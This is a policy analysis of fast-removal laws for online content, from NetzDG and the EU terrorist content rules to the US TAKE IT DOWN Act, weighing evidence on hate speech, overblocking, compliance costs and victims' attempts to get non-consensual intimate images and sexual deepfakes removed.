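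They also built a synthetic control, a weighted average of 21 other countries chosen to track Germany's hate crimes before the law. The comparison implies about 250 fewer hate crimes a year in Germany. This estimate deserves less weight than the municipal one because it depends on a single country's trend after 2017 and on national records of uneven quality. Neither result is much evidence about sexual deepfakes, because their harm comes from people seeing the image, not from attacks that viewers later plan together.

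Using web-traffic estimates for 36 countries, Jiménez Durán and colleagues also found that the number of people using the affected platforms in Germany rose by 8.1% relative to other platforms and countries. This is relevant to other removal laws because it suggests that stricter moderation did not drive users away, as platforms might fear, though hate speech may put off more people than intimate images do.

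### How much hate stays up

Average toxicity can fall modestly while most hateful posts stay online, and Tonneau and colleagues found that most do. They collected all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about ten minutes after each was posted. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them in eight languages. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed violent hateful tweets no more often than other hateful tweets, and removal was no more common in German than in languages without a comparable law.

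This does not prove that Twitter was breaking NetzDG. The labels followed Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, which covers posts that are legal in Germany. The law's removal deadlines also started only when someone complained, so Twitter could leave an unreported tweet up for five months without missing one. The researchers could not know which tweets had been reported. The five months also include Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022, although the earlier moderation team stayed for about the first month and had not promptly removed even the most obvious violent hate.

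Civil society groups interviewed for Griffin's *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* (2021) saw little effect from Germany's law on how common or visible hate speech was. Griffin argues that a removal duty that depends on individual complaints misses much of it, since followers of a hateful account are unlikely to report what they came to read. The person shown in a sexual deepfake has a much stronger motive to report it, but may never see it if it circulates in a closed group, whose members may have joined to see such images.

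Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear from Twitter than neutral ones, and adult content 17 points more likely, after adjustment for other features of the tweets and accounts. Platforms can therefore remove some kinds of content much more consistently than hate. The result for scams is relevant to fraudulent impersonation, though a crude text scam is easier to spot than a convincing video of an economist. The result for adult content does not distinguish between consensual and non-consensual material.

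### Vanished comments and wrongful removal

Critics of NetzDG predicted that platforms would delete posts without properly assessing them. Echikson and Knodt's early assessment, *Germany’s NetzDG* (2018), concluded that this had not happened and that the law had not led to mass requests for removal. The second conclusion looks dated given the 2.7 million complaints in 2022. The main evidence on the first comes from *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression.

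Its researchers collected 1,276,731 comments from 60 large, mostly political Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in June and July 2023. Legal experts then judged the 43,497 that disappeared under each country's criminal law. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of these were lawful, and more than half were ordinary expressions of opinion, without insults or hate. The last column below multiplies the first two to give the number of lawful comments that disappeared per 1,000 posted.

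| Country and platform | Comments that vanished | Lawful share of those | Lawful comments lost per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |

The study's main weakness is that nobody outside the platforms could tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. It is not overblocking when people delete their own comments, for example after an argument. Platforms also remove spam and incomprehensible text under their own rules, and most of that is lawful.

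The Future of Free Speech suggests that the high German percentages could reflect NetzDG, because platforms may have deleted too much to avoid fines. The evidence in the table is mixed. German YouTube channels lost the most lawful comments, but German Facebook pages lost about half as many per 1,000 as French pages did, although France had no 24-hour law in force. An earlier Danish study that the think tank cites found that only 1.1% of removed comments on five media pages were illegal. The other 98.9% were lawful, the same share as on German YouTube, although Denmark had no such law either.

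The share of deleted comments that were lawful is also a poor measure of error, because it depends on how many illegal comments there were to delete. It would rise if people wrote fewer illegal comments, even if moderators made the same number of mistakes. To isolate the effect of a deadline, researchers would need to know who deleted each comment, why, and what happened before the law. The study cannot estimate wrongful removal of intimate images because its legal analysis excluded "revenge porn".

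### Why France's law fell and the EU's survived

France tried to go further than Germany with the Avia law, passed in May 2020, which set two removal deadlines. Platforms would have had 24 hours after a user's report to remove manifestly illegal hate speech and certain sexual content, and one hour after an official demand to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Truong and colleagues list the law among those that required fast removal, but neither deadline took effect. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they come into force, struck them down on 18 June 2020.

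The Council objected to the one-hour rule because officials alone would have decided what was illegal. A company would have had to comply before it could get a judge's decision, and an appeal would not have suspended the order. Failure to comply carried up to a year in prison and a €250,000 fine. The Council accepted the aim of fighting terrorist and child abuse content but found the restriction on free expression disproportionate.

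The 24-hour rule failed for reasons that apply more closely to the current laws on intimate images. Companies would have had to assess every reported post, however many there were, without a judge and against a range of offences, some of which take legal expertise or knowledge of the context to identify. A fine of up to €250,000 would have applied from the first failure, and the law had no clear defence for a company that received many reports at once. The Council concluded that the rule would have encouraged companies to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was manifestly illegal.

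NetzDG was less strict on several of these points. It allowed seven days for less obvious cases, punished only systematic failures and required a court ruling on disputed content before a fine. A deadline limited to NCII would also avoid part of the French objection, because reviewers would consider one type of violation instead of a long list of speech offences. The company would still have to judge consent without a court.

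The EU's regulation on terrorist content, Regulation 2021/784, kept the one-hour limit but added checks. An authority in any member state can send a removal order to any host that offers services in the EU. The order must identify the content and give reasons. The host then has one hour from receipt to remove the content or block it throughout the EU. The regulation excludes material published for education, journalism, art or research, including material that aims to counter terrorism.

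A host must comply with an order from another country before any review takes place. If a Spanish authority sends an order to a host based in Ireland, the Irish authority receives a copy and has 72 hours to examine it on its own initiative. The host or the uploader can also request a review within 48 hours, and the Irish authority then has 72 hours to decide. If it finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order loses its legal effect and the host must restore the content. A wrongly removed post could therefore stay down for about five days if the uploader took the full 48 hours to request a review.

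The regulation has no general exemption for small hosts. Except in an emergency, an authority must explain the procedure to a host at least 12 hours before first sending it an order. The hour does not run while a host cannot comply for reasons beyond its control, such as a technical failure, or while it waits for the authority to correct an obvious error. Authorities must also consider a company's size and finances when setting a penalty. In August 2022 the French Constitutional Council upheld the national law that applies the regulation, citing the independent check on orders and the right to a fast court ruling.

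Officials have used this power sparingly. In its first report on the regulation, published in February 2024, the European Commission counted at least 349 orders from authorities in six countries up to the end of 2023. That is about 18 a month. By comparison, four platforms received an average of 226,000 NetzDG complaints a month in 2022. The two regimes cover different content, but the gap also shows how strongly volume depends on whether official orders or complaints trigger the deadline.

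For a sexual deepfake, the wait for a removal order could cancel the benefit of the one-hour limit. If the police need three days to confirm a victim's identity and write the order, the image stays online for up to 73 hours after she contacts them, even though the host meets the deadline. A platform that acts on her own report within 48 hours would be faster.

### What compliance cost

NetzDG's costs are the best documented, but the figures measure different things. The first row below is a forecast, the second comes from the government's evaluation, the third combines reported staff numbers with assumed wages, and the fourth is a simulation.

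| Source | What it covers | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deutscher Bundestag's bill, 2017 | Predicted cost to all affected networks | €28 million |
| Government evaluation, as quoted by Wagener and Cade | Compliance cost to the German economy | €20.4 million |
| Wagener and Cade, for 2022 | Pay of review staff at four platforms | About $9 million to $26 million |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Simulated cost of preventing 80% of exposure to German-language hate on Twitter | $21 million |

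Of the predicted €28 million, €25 million was for handling complaints, €2 million for public reports and €1 million for legal representatives. The bill's estimate was based on at least 500,000 complaints a year and at most ten networks that would have to report. Germany's Federal Statistical Office measured the costs two years after the law took effect and delivered the results in March 2020 for the government's evaluation. The evaluation's total, as quoted by Wagener and Cade, is about a quarter below the forecast for the networks.

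That figure predates the complaint volumes of 2022, but Wagener and Cade divided it by that year's 5,138 extra removals to get a cost of €3,978 each. Dividing by such a small number makes the law look extremely expensive. Spread over all 2.7 million complaints, the same staff costs come to between $3 and $10 per complaint, or $21 to $62 per removal. These amounts are a better guide to the cost of running a review team, because the team has to read every complaint, justified or not.

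Their staff total also seems to be wrong. They count 441 people across the four platforms, but the figures in their table add up to 413 for the first half of 2022 and 405 for the second. Adding both half-year figures for Facebook and Instagram to YouTube's, and leaving out Twitter's, gives 441. The error raises their pay estimates by about 7 to 9%. But those estimates cover only the reviewers' pay, not software, managers or outside lawyers.

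Wagener and Cade also estimate that the law took up 27.1 million minutes of users' time, assuming ten minutes per complaint, a figure nobody measured. Ten minutes is plausible for a long legal form but seems too long for the option in Twitter's ordinary menu, where a user had to choose a section of the criminal code and confirm a warning against false reports.

The simulated cost of $21 million has a 95% confidence interval of $8 million to $30 million and assumes that reviewers are paid $20 an hour. In the simulation, software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people review the highest-ranked ones first. NetzDG required far less, because it did not oblige platforms to search for illegal posts. Tonneau and colleagues note that the cost is less than half the maximum fine, so a platform that expected to pay the full fine would save money by moderating,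 but the actual fines under NetzDG gave platforms little reason to expect that.

The government also bore costs. The 2017 bill predicted about €4 million a year for the Federal Office of Justice, including 39.5 new posts, plus €350,000 to set up its computer systems and €300,000 a year for the courts. The EU regulation gives the state more of the work, because officials have to find and assess the content before they write an order. The host receives their assessment, so it needs less legal review of its own, though it still has to check orders for errors and decide whether to contest them.

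A host's main cost under a one-hour limit is keeping someone on duty at all times, because an order can arrive at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. Covering all 8,760 hours in a year with one person on duty takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. At $20 an hour, that is $175,200 a year. A host would pay this even if it received only one order a year, while a platform that handles 100,000 urgent reports a year would pay $1.75 per report, plus the cost of the extra reviewers it would need.

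In practice, the owner of a small site is more likely to be on call overnight. That costs little, but it fails if the owner is on a flight, and it works only if someone else has already decided that the content is illegal. A victim's report of an intimate image comes with no such decision, so the owner would also have to assess consent and identity within the hour. NetzDG avoided the problem by exempting networks with fewer than two million registered users. That exemption would be harder to justify for NCII, because an image on a small forum can be just as damaging as one on Facebook.

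## Fifty AI-generated nudes reported to X: does legal force change the response?

Germany introduced NetzDG's fines together with its 24-hour limit, so the German data can't show how much each contributed. A small experiment on X, formerly Twitter, comes closer to isolating legal pressure. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes and reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own ban on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks.

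The experiment took place before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, when no federal statute required X to remove an intimate image of an adult. By contrast, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a platform from liability for its users' copyright infringements only if the platform removes the material promptly after a valid notice.

### How the audit worked

The researchers used an image generator to create five pictures, each of a different fictional woman, nude from the waist up with her face visible. They opened ten X accounts, and each account posted all five pictures with pornographic hashtags. They reported the posts from five accounts through the copyright form and those from the other five through the non-consensual nudity form, so both forms received reports about the same pictures. Separate accounts in the fictional women's names submitted one report for each post.

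The team worded the complaints as similarly as possible. In one version the woman claimed copyright in the photo, and in the other she wrote that it was a photo of her. In both, she said she did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately. The copyright version also included the legal statements that the DMCA requires, because X had asked for more information after receiving a shorter notice in a trial run. In another trial, X left up an identical copy of a reported picture, even when the same account had posted both.

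The researchers used fictional subjects so they could study the problem without circulating a real victim's images. Image generators sometimes reproduce faces from their training data, so the team ran each picture through facial-recognition software and reverse-image searches and kept only the ones without a match. They chose X over Reddit because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures, and they used new accounts with few followers to limit the audience.

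| | Copyright notice | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Age of posts when reported | 17–19 days | 10–12 days |
| Removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Time from report to removal | 13–25 hours, mean 20.3 | None removed |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X's written policy promised immediate and permanent suspension for anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity, but X neither penalized nor notified the five accounts in the non-consensual nudity half of the experiment. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright half and emailed each of them the full copyright report.

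### Legal exposure without a fixed deadline

Timing doesn't explain the gap, because the team filed the nudity reports a week before the copyright notices that led X to remove the other images. Audience size doesn't explain it either, since both sets of images had about the same tiny audience. X might have taken a nudity report about a widely seen picture more seriously, but the experiment could not test that.

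The gap may arise partly because consent is harder to judge than copyright, especially on a platform that allows consensual pornography. But X could have asked for proof, as it did after the short copyright notice. Instead, it did not respond.

The DMCA sets no deadline in hours, so the audit is evidence about the effect of liability rather than of a deadline. Facing that liability, X removed the images in an average of less than half the 48 hours that Congress later allowed. Testing whether a fixed deadline adds anything would require comparing two laws with the same penalties, only one of which sets a deadline. The TAKE IT DOWN Act may also expose platforms to less legal risk than copyright law does. Any copyright owner can sue a platform that has lost its safe harbour, but only the FTC can enforce the Act's removal duty, and it can't pursue every missed report.

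X also verified little in the copyright half of the study. It accepted all 25 notices, even though the complainants did not exist, the team had picked their street addresses at random and the pictures came from an image generator. A law that made platforms respond as readily to NCII reports could also lead them to check those reports as little. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the study's lead author, who argues that legal pressure works but warns that mandatory fast removal "risks creating collateral damage".

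The sample is effectively smaller than 50 posts. X removed all the reported copies of a given picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals probably reflect about five decisions. This makes the average removal time of 20.3 hours imprecise, but it hardly weakens the main finding that X removed every post in one group and none in the other. A bigger limitation is that the audit covers only one platform in 2024, under an owner who had made free speech a priority. Other companies may have enforced their own policies better.

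X may also have improved since. According to CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes*, it now offers a reporting option for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and its Safety account declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual intimate images as enforcement began in May 2026. Neither shows how X handles the reports it receives. That November, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of AI-made intimate images on X, still cited the audit when it argued for dedicated reporting channels and rapid removal.

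The EU's database would not reveal a failure like this, because a report a platform ignores leads to no decision and so never appears there. The researchers could measure it only because they had sent the reports themselves.

### Why copyright is a poor substitute

Many victims can't use the faster channel, the DMCA, because they don't own the copyright to the image. *Take Down*, a guide for victims from Without My Consent, explains that the person who takes a photograph usually owns the copyright. A woman can therefore use the DMCA to remove a nude selfie, but usually not a video that her partner filmed. The victim of a sexual deepfake did not make the image, and she may not own the copyright to the profile photograph that somebody used to produce it.

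A victim who does own the copyright has to give her full name and address, and X passes the complaint on to the person who posted the image. This is a serious risk if that person is a violent former partner who doesn't know where she lives. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports that *A Law of One's Own* (2024), by the same research team, examined data from Lumen, an archive of removal requests, and judged the DMCA insufficient for the amount of NCII online.

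Legal exposure also matters only to companies that expect enforcement. One deepfake site in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) appears to honour neither copyright notices nor TAKE IT DOWN requests.

### The work of reporting

The audit's researchers knew where all 50 images of fictional women were, but real victims have a much harder time finding theirs. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, presented at a 2026 conference, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had tried to report NCII. They recruited participants through Instagram advertisements, university mailing lists, social media accounts popular with survivors and an advocacy organisation. The interviews took place between April and August 2025 and averaged 106 minutes, with a consultant trained in trauma support present.

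The incidents dated from 2011 to 2024, and five of the participants were minors at the time. Three participants were able to stop reporting within a day, seven needed between several months and three years, two were still reporting when the researchers spoke to them, and one gave no duration. The three who stopped within a day were all minors, which may reflect platforms' stricter treatment of child sexual abuse material, but the other two minors needed months. Some participants deliberately avoided finding out about new copies, so an end to reporting did not always mean that the images were gone.

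One participant, whose nude photographs someone had stolen from Snapchat, no longer had copies of them. To report the pictures to Google, the participant had to find them on the sites hosting them and submit screenshots, while worrying that someone might hack Google and steal the images again. Others searched through dozens of pages of other victims' photographs to find their own.

The interviewees also had to fit what had happened into the categories in the platforms' reporting menus. A stranger had used one interviewee's erotic photos in a fake Instagram account. The interviewee could report it as impersonation, harassment or sexual content, but not all three, and searched online for advice on which was most likely to work. They then asked friends to report the account too, and reported it themselves every day until Instagram disabled it for three days.

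Victims' attempts to protect themselves sometimes made reporting harder. Reddit stopped letting one teenager report the man threatening her after she repeatedly blocked and unblocked him. On Discord, she deleted his messages because they were painful to see, and lost the evidence she needed for a report.

A removal deadline would have helped with some of this. One woman's pictures stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, long enough for people to download and repost them elsewhere. She wanted platforms to hide reported images during review. But after she learned one site's procedure, the pictures would appear on another site with a different procedure, where no deadline would start until she reported them again.

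Reposting can undo even a quick removal. The participant with the stolen Snapchat photographs described completing a form every 48 to 72 hours because the host sites kept reuploading the pictures, sometimes within a day of a successful removal. Suppose an image always returns 24 hours after a platform removes it. If the victim notices at once and the platform takes the full time allowed, the image is visible 67% of the time under a 48-hour limit and 11% under a three-hour limit. If she needs two days to find each new copy, it is visible 80% and 68% of the time. The shorter limit still helps, but most of its advantage depends on the victim searching constantly.

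The interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Qiwei and colleagues sought out people with extensive experience of reporting, which probably favoured difficult cases. They also interviewed only people who had started a report, and so missed those who gave up before that or never discovered the images. Most of the cases did not centre on deepfakes, and all predate enforcement of the American law.

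### Seven platforms' reporting systems

*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a Harvard white paper comparing reporting systems, suggests that many of the obstacles persisted into 2026. Between February and May, the researchers went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, and recorded each screen, category and instruction that a victim would encounter. This method can identify a confusing form, but it can't measure how often or how quickly a company removes what people report.

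Reporting options had improved somewhat. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) covered 45 platforms, including pornographic sites and forums. Only 24 let people report a particular picture or video directly, and only seven of those had an option specifically for this kind of abuse. By 2026, all seven large platforms in the Harvard comparison offered some way to report NCII without an account. Reddit listed both non-consensual intimate media and the TAKE IT DOWN Act among its main reporting categories.

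The right reporting option was harder to find on other platforms. Facebook and Instagram put it under bullying or adult content, and TikTok put it under violence or sexual content. Snapchat asked victims to report both in the app and through a web form. Google and Snapchat accepted reports from people without accounts, but suggested that signing in or giving a username would get better results.

Some forms also asked for a written account of the abuse. Victims can use it to explain context that a menu leaves out, but it can be hard to write. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which volunteers struggled to describe the abuse even though it had not happened to them. Harlan and colleagues found that platforms did not make clear how they would use these accounts or whether a person would read them.

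None of the seven platforms gave a clear timeline for a decision. X promised a notification after "a few days", and Meta a review "as quickly as possible". During the review, TikTok and X hid a reported post from the person who reported it but left it visible to everyone else, so a victim could easily think the image was gone. Harlan and colleagues expected the 48-hour limit to improve on these open-ended waits. Most of their research took place before enforcement began on 19 May.

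Harlan and colleagues recommend that platforms remove a reported image first and verify the report afterwards, with an appeal for the uploader. This would cut the time between notice and removal almost to zero, a larger reduction than any existing removal deadline requires. It would also let anyone take down a lawful nude for as long as the review lasted. X accepted 25 notices from invented people, which shows how easily that could happen. Harlan and colleagues consider temporary overblocking much less harmful than leaving real NCII up. Adult performers might disagree, because they could lose income every time someone filed a false report.

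Between October and December 2025, users appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored 750,000 of the items, or about 84%. These figures cover nudity in general and only contested decisions, so they are not an error rate for NCII reports. But they suggest that Meta makes many mistakes when it removes nudity, and that appeals often correct them.

Public data on NCII reports are sparse, and only X and Reddit counted them separately. X received 76,392 in the second half of 2024. Reddit received 137,536 in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. The rest could include false reports, duplicates and real abuse that reviewers failed to recognise.

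### Images the victim has not found

Harlan and colleagues point out that even looking for an image carries risks. A recommendation system may count searches as interest and make the image more prominent, although the researchers did not measure this effect. An abusive partner who has installed spyware on a woman's phone could also learn from her searches that she is trying to have the images removed.

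StopNCII, a hash-matching service run by SWGfL, spares victims from filing a separate report with each participating platform. A victim creates a fingerprint of the image on her own device, so she never has to send the image itself, and a match can block a copy before anyone sees it. But companies join voluntarily, altered versions may need new fingerprints, and an edited video can escape detection.

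She also needs the file to make the fingerprint. This works well for a photograph she sent to a partner and still has on her phone, but not for a sexual deepfake that someone else made and shared in a private group, unless she or someone she knows obtains a copy.

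## The US TAKE IT DOWN Act: 48 hours from a victim's request

No federal law required X to remove the nudes that researchers reported to it in the 2024 audit. Congress created that duty with the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill, according to Ortutay's *Trump signs bipartisan Take It Down Act to fight ‘revenge porn’* (2025). The House passed it 409 to 2, as TIME reported, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

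The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. This provision took effect immediately. Section 3, which requires platforms to remove such images, gave them a year to prepare, so the 48-hour limit has applied only since 19 May 2026.

### Platforms and images

The Act applies to any website, online service or app that serves the public and primarily provides a forum for user content, such as messages, videos, images or games. It also applies to sites that regularly publish NCII as part of their business, even if the owner chooses the content. Broadband providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish material chosen by the provider and have only incidental comments or chat. A newspaper's website is therefore exempt, but a social network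 where a reader reposts the newspaper's photograph is covered.

Unlike NetzDG, the American law sets no minimum platform size. It also covers non-profit organisations, so a volunteer who runs a small forum has the same 48 hours as Meta.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects the definition to apply to individual services rather than whole companies, so it would cover a photo-sharing feature run by a firm in another line of business. But IAPP considers it unclear how broadly the FTC will read the word "service". It is also unclear whether the definition covers search engines, because they index what users post elsewhere and do not primarily provide a forum for it.

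The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 federal law that lets victims sue people who share such images. The definition covers uncovered genitals, pubic areas and anuses, the uncovered nipples of women and girls past puberty, sexual fluids, and sexually explicit conduct. The person shown must be identifiable from a face, a likeness or another feature such as a birthmark.

A "digital forgery" is an intimate image of an identifiable person that somebody made or altered with software, including AI. It must also look real enough that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic image. The nudified picture of the colleague would normally qualify, but a cartoon or a crude montage might not. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who studies AI-generated abuse images, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that pictures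 in bikinis or lingerie fall outside the definition.

The removal duty is broader than the crime. Publishing an intimate image of an adult is a crime only if the image is not a matter of public concern, the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and the publication causes harm or is meant to. Section 3 sets none of these conditions for removal, requiring only that the image be intimate, show an identifiable person, and have been published without that person's consent.

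This helps victims, because nobody has to prove the uploader's motive before a platform acts. An adult performer could apparently also use the process against a pirated copy of a video she sells. But a politician could demand removal of a genuine picture that a court would consider newsworthy, and the platform would have no public-interest exception.

### The request and the 48 hours

A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

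- a physical or electronic signature of the person shown or an authorised representative
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide
- contact details

The Act does not require proof of identity or a statement under oath, and it does not specify how much information about consent is enough. The 48 hours start only when the platform receives a valid request, so a platform can reply to a vague one with questions and still meet the deadline. That is reasonable if the victim forgot to include a link, but a reluctant company could also ask questions to delay removal.

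Once the request is valid, the platform must remove the image "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC puts this more strongly in its guide for businesses, which says that platforms "must find and remove" duplicates and that victims need not report each one. The law firm Orrick considers the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear (*Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

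The word "known" is ambiguous too. It could mean copies that moderators have already seen, or any copy that software could match to the reported picture. A cropped version is not identical on either reading. Pfefferkorn also doubts that the duty to find duplicates is constitutional. She notes that the federal law on child sexual abuse material does not make platforms search for it because of constitutional concerns.

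The FTC also recommends that platforms give each request a tracking number, tell people whether they removed the image and, if not, why, and let people submit a request directly from the photo or video. The Act itself requires a working process for requesting removal and a clear, conspicuous notice that explains in plain language how to use it.

The Act does much less for people whose content a platform removes. The platform need not notify them, hear an appeal or restore an image it removed by mistake, and the Act has no penalty for a false request. It also protects the platform from claims over good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but only if the removal was based on facts or circumstances from which unlawful publication is "apparent". A company that deleted every reported image without looking at it might have trouble meeting that condition, though an uploader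 would still need a legal claim worth bringing.

The penalty of up to $53,088 per violation applies only to a failure to "reasonably comply". A platform that examined a request carefully and rejected it by mistake could argue that it had complied reasonably. No court has yet decided how much error this standard allows.

### Enforcement since May 2026

About a week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them how the FTC interprets the law. On 19 May the FTC opened an online portal for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them.

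The next day, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, but did not publish their names. According to the FTC's template for the letter, staff had "reason to believe" that each site was a covered platform without a removal process. The letter was not a formal finding that the company had broken the law, but it asked for a reply within 48 hours.

A removal process may achieve little on such sites. If a tool shows the fake only to the man who ordered it, the colleague it depicts does not know there is anything to report. Feiner's *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the removal duty applies to images an AI tool produces privately.

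The FTC's later steps were mainly public education. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It also scheduled *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), a December session for librarians. By early December it did not appear to have sued or fined any platform under section 3, or published how many complaints it had received. In October it sued a company that sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), but that case concerns allegedly misleading promises to customers, not a platform's failure to remove anything.

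Six and a half months without a case is weak evidence that the FTC is neglecting the law. Germany's regulator took about a year and a half to issue its first NetzDG fine, and investigators need time to collect rejected requests and establish that they were valid. But until the FTC brings cases, companies can't learn how strictly it will enforce the deadline.

Prosecutors have moved faster with the criminal part of the Act. In April 2026 James Strahler, a 37-year-old man from Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes this as the first conviction. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that federal authorities also arrested two people in New York and seized the domains of two sites that published sexual deepfakes of famous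 women. A seizure can take thousands of images offline at once, and it doesn't depend on the 48-hour limit or on anyone's request.

Nobody appears to have challenged the removal duty in court either. In the closest case, which Masnick (2026) discusses on Techdirt, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 over Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. A challenge to section 3 may have to wait until the FTC tries to penalise a company, since complying costs most platforms little and fighting a law against sexual abuse would be unpopular.

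### Reporting forms on 16 platforms

Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked the reporting options for AI-made intimate images on 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found some way to report such images on every platform except Apple's App Store. Apple's form for reporting an app listed "pornography" as a reason but had no option specific to this abuse, and Apple did not reply to Indicator's questions.

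The forms varied in quality. X had an option that named the Act. TikTok and YouTube had dedicated web forms, but Indicator could not find an equivalent in their apps. On Bluesky, users needed an account and had to choose "Adult content" and then "Adult deepfake content". Indicator found no form for people without accounts on five of the 16 platforms, although Roblox and one other company promised to offer one from 19 May.

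A victim also has to find the form from outside the platform. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, who found that ads for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results. Some of those services do not specialise in sexual deepfakes.

Indicator checked what victims could submit, but not what platforms did with the reports. In 2024, X already had a form for reporting non-consensual nudity, but it left up every image that Qiwei and colleagues reported through that form. To test compliance with the new law, researchers would have to repeat that experiment, or the FTC would have to compare complaints with the platforms' own records.

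### The cost of refusing and the cost of removing

If a wrongful refusal costs a platform the full $53,088 and a wrongful removal costs it an assumed $50 in lost goodwill, the overblocking formula given earlier makes removal cheaper whenever the request has more than a 50/(50 + 53,088) chance of being valid, or about 0.1%. A platform that cared only about money would grant a request even if it put the odds at 500 to 1 against the request being valid.

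Less certain enforcement raises this threshold steeply.

| Chance of a penalty for a wrongful refusal | Average cost of a wrongful refusal | Removal is cheaper if the chance of validity is above |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $53,088 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | $531 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $53 | 48.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | 90.4% |

With no known fines so far, a company can't tell which row applies to it. Large platforms may still be cautious because they receive so many reports. Reddit took no action on roughly 69,000 NCII reports in the first half of 2025. If 1% of them had been valid requests under the Act, and the FTC had won the maximum penalty for each, the penalties would have totaled about $37 million.

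A news story about a platform's refusal to remove a schoolgirl's pictures could cost the platform far more than an annoyed user would. If such stories add an average of $500 to the cost of each wrongful refusal, the threshold in the third row falls from 48.5% to 8.3%. But a subscription site might lose $5,000 in revenue by wrongly removing a popular performer's video. With a 1-in-100 chance of a penalty, that site would save money by refusing any request with less than about a 90% chance of being valid.

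The simple model also leaves out the option of reviewing the image. Suppose half of all requests are valid, review costs $2 per request, and reviewers catch every invalid one. Removing every image without review costs an average of $25 per request. Review costs $2 plus the penalties for valid requests that reviewers reject by mistake. If each mistake costs the full fine, review is cheaper only if reviewers wrongly reject fewer than about 0.09% of valid requests. If the FTC penalises only one mistake in a hundred, review is still cheaper when they wrongly reject almost 9%.

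Cheap review therefore protects some lawful content much better than other lawful content. If someone reports a news article or an image of a clothed politician, a reviewer can see within seconds that the request is invalid, and the risk of a mistake is tiny. But a nude that an adult performer published herself can look just like the content in a valid request, so the chance that the request is genuine stays well above 0.1%, and removal is the safer choice for the company.

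### Objections and replies

Pfefferkorn argues that the short deadline, the large fines and the protection from liability for wrongful removals together encourage platforms to remove content without investigating. She expects sex workers and queer and trans people to suffer most. The calculation above supports her concern about sexual content.

Before the Act passed, civil liberties groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) raised similar objections in a letter to the Senate, which organisations such as the Authors Guild and the Freedom of the Press Foundation also signed. EFF argues that the removal system is unnecessary because other laws already help victims, and that it covers a much broader category of content than it should. The missing public-concern exception gives that criticism some force. But the other laws EFF wants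 enforced had not made X respond to a nudity report in 2024.

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* blames the process in Congress for some of the law's faults. Senator Cory Booker delayed the bill in 2024 over vague language and broad criminal penalties and won a few modest changes, but the House then skipped any real debate over the bill's wording.

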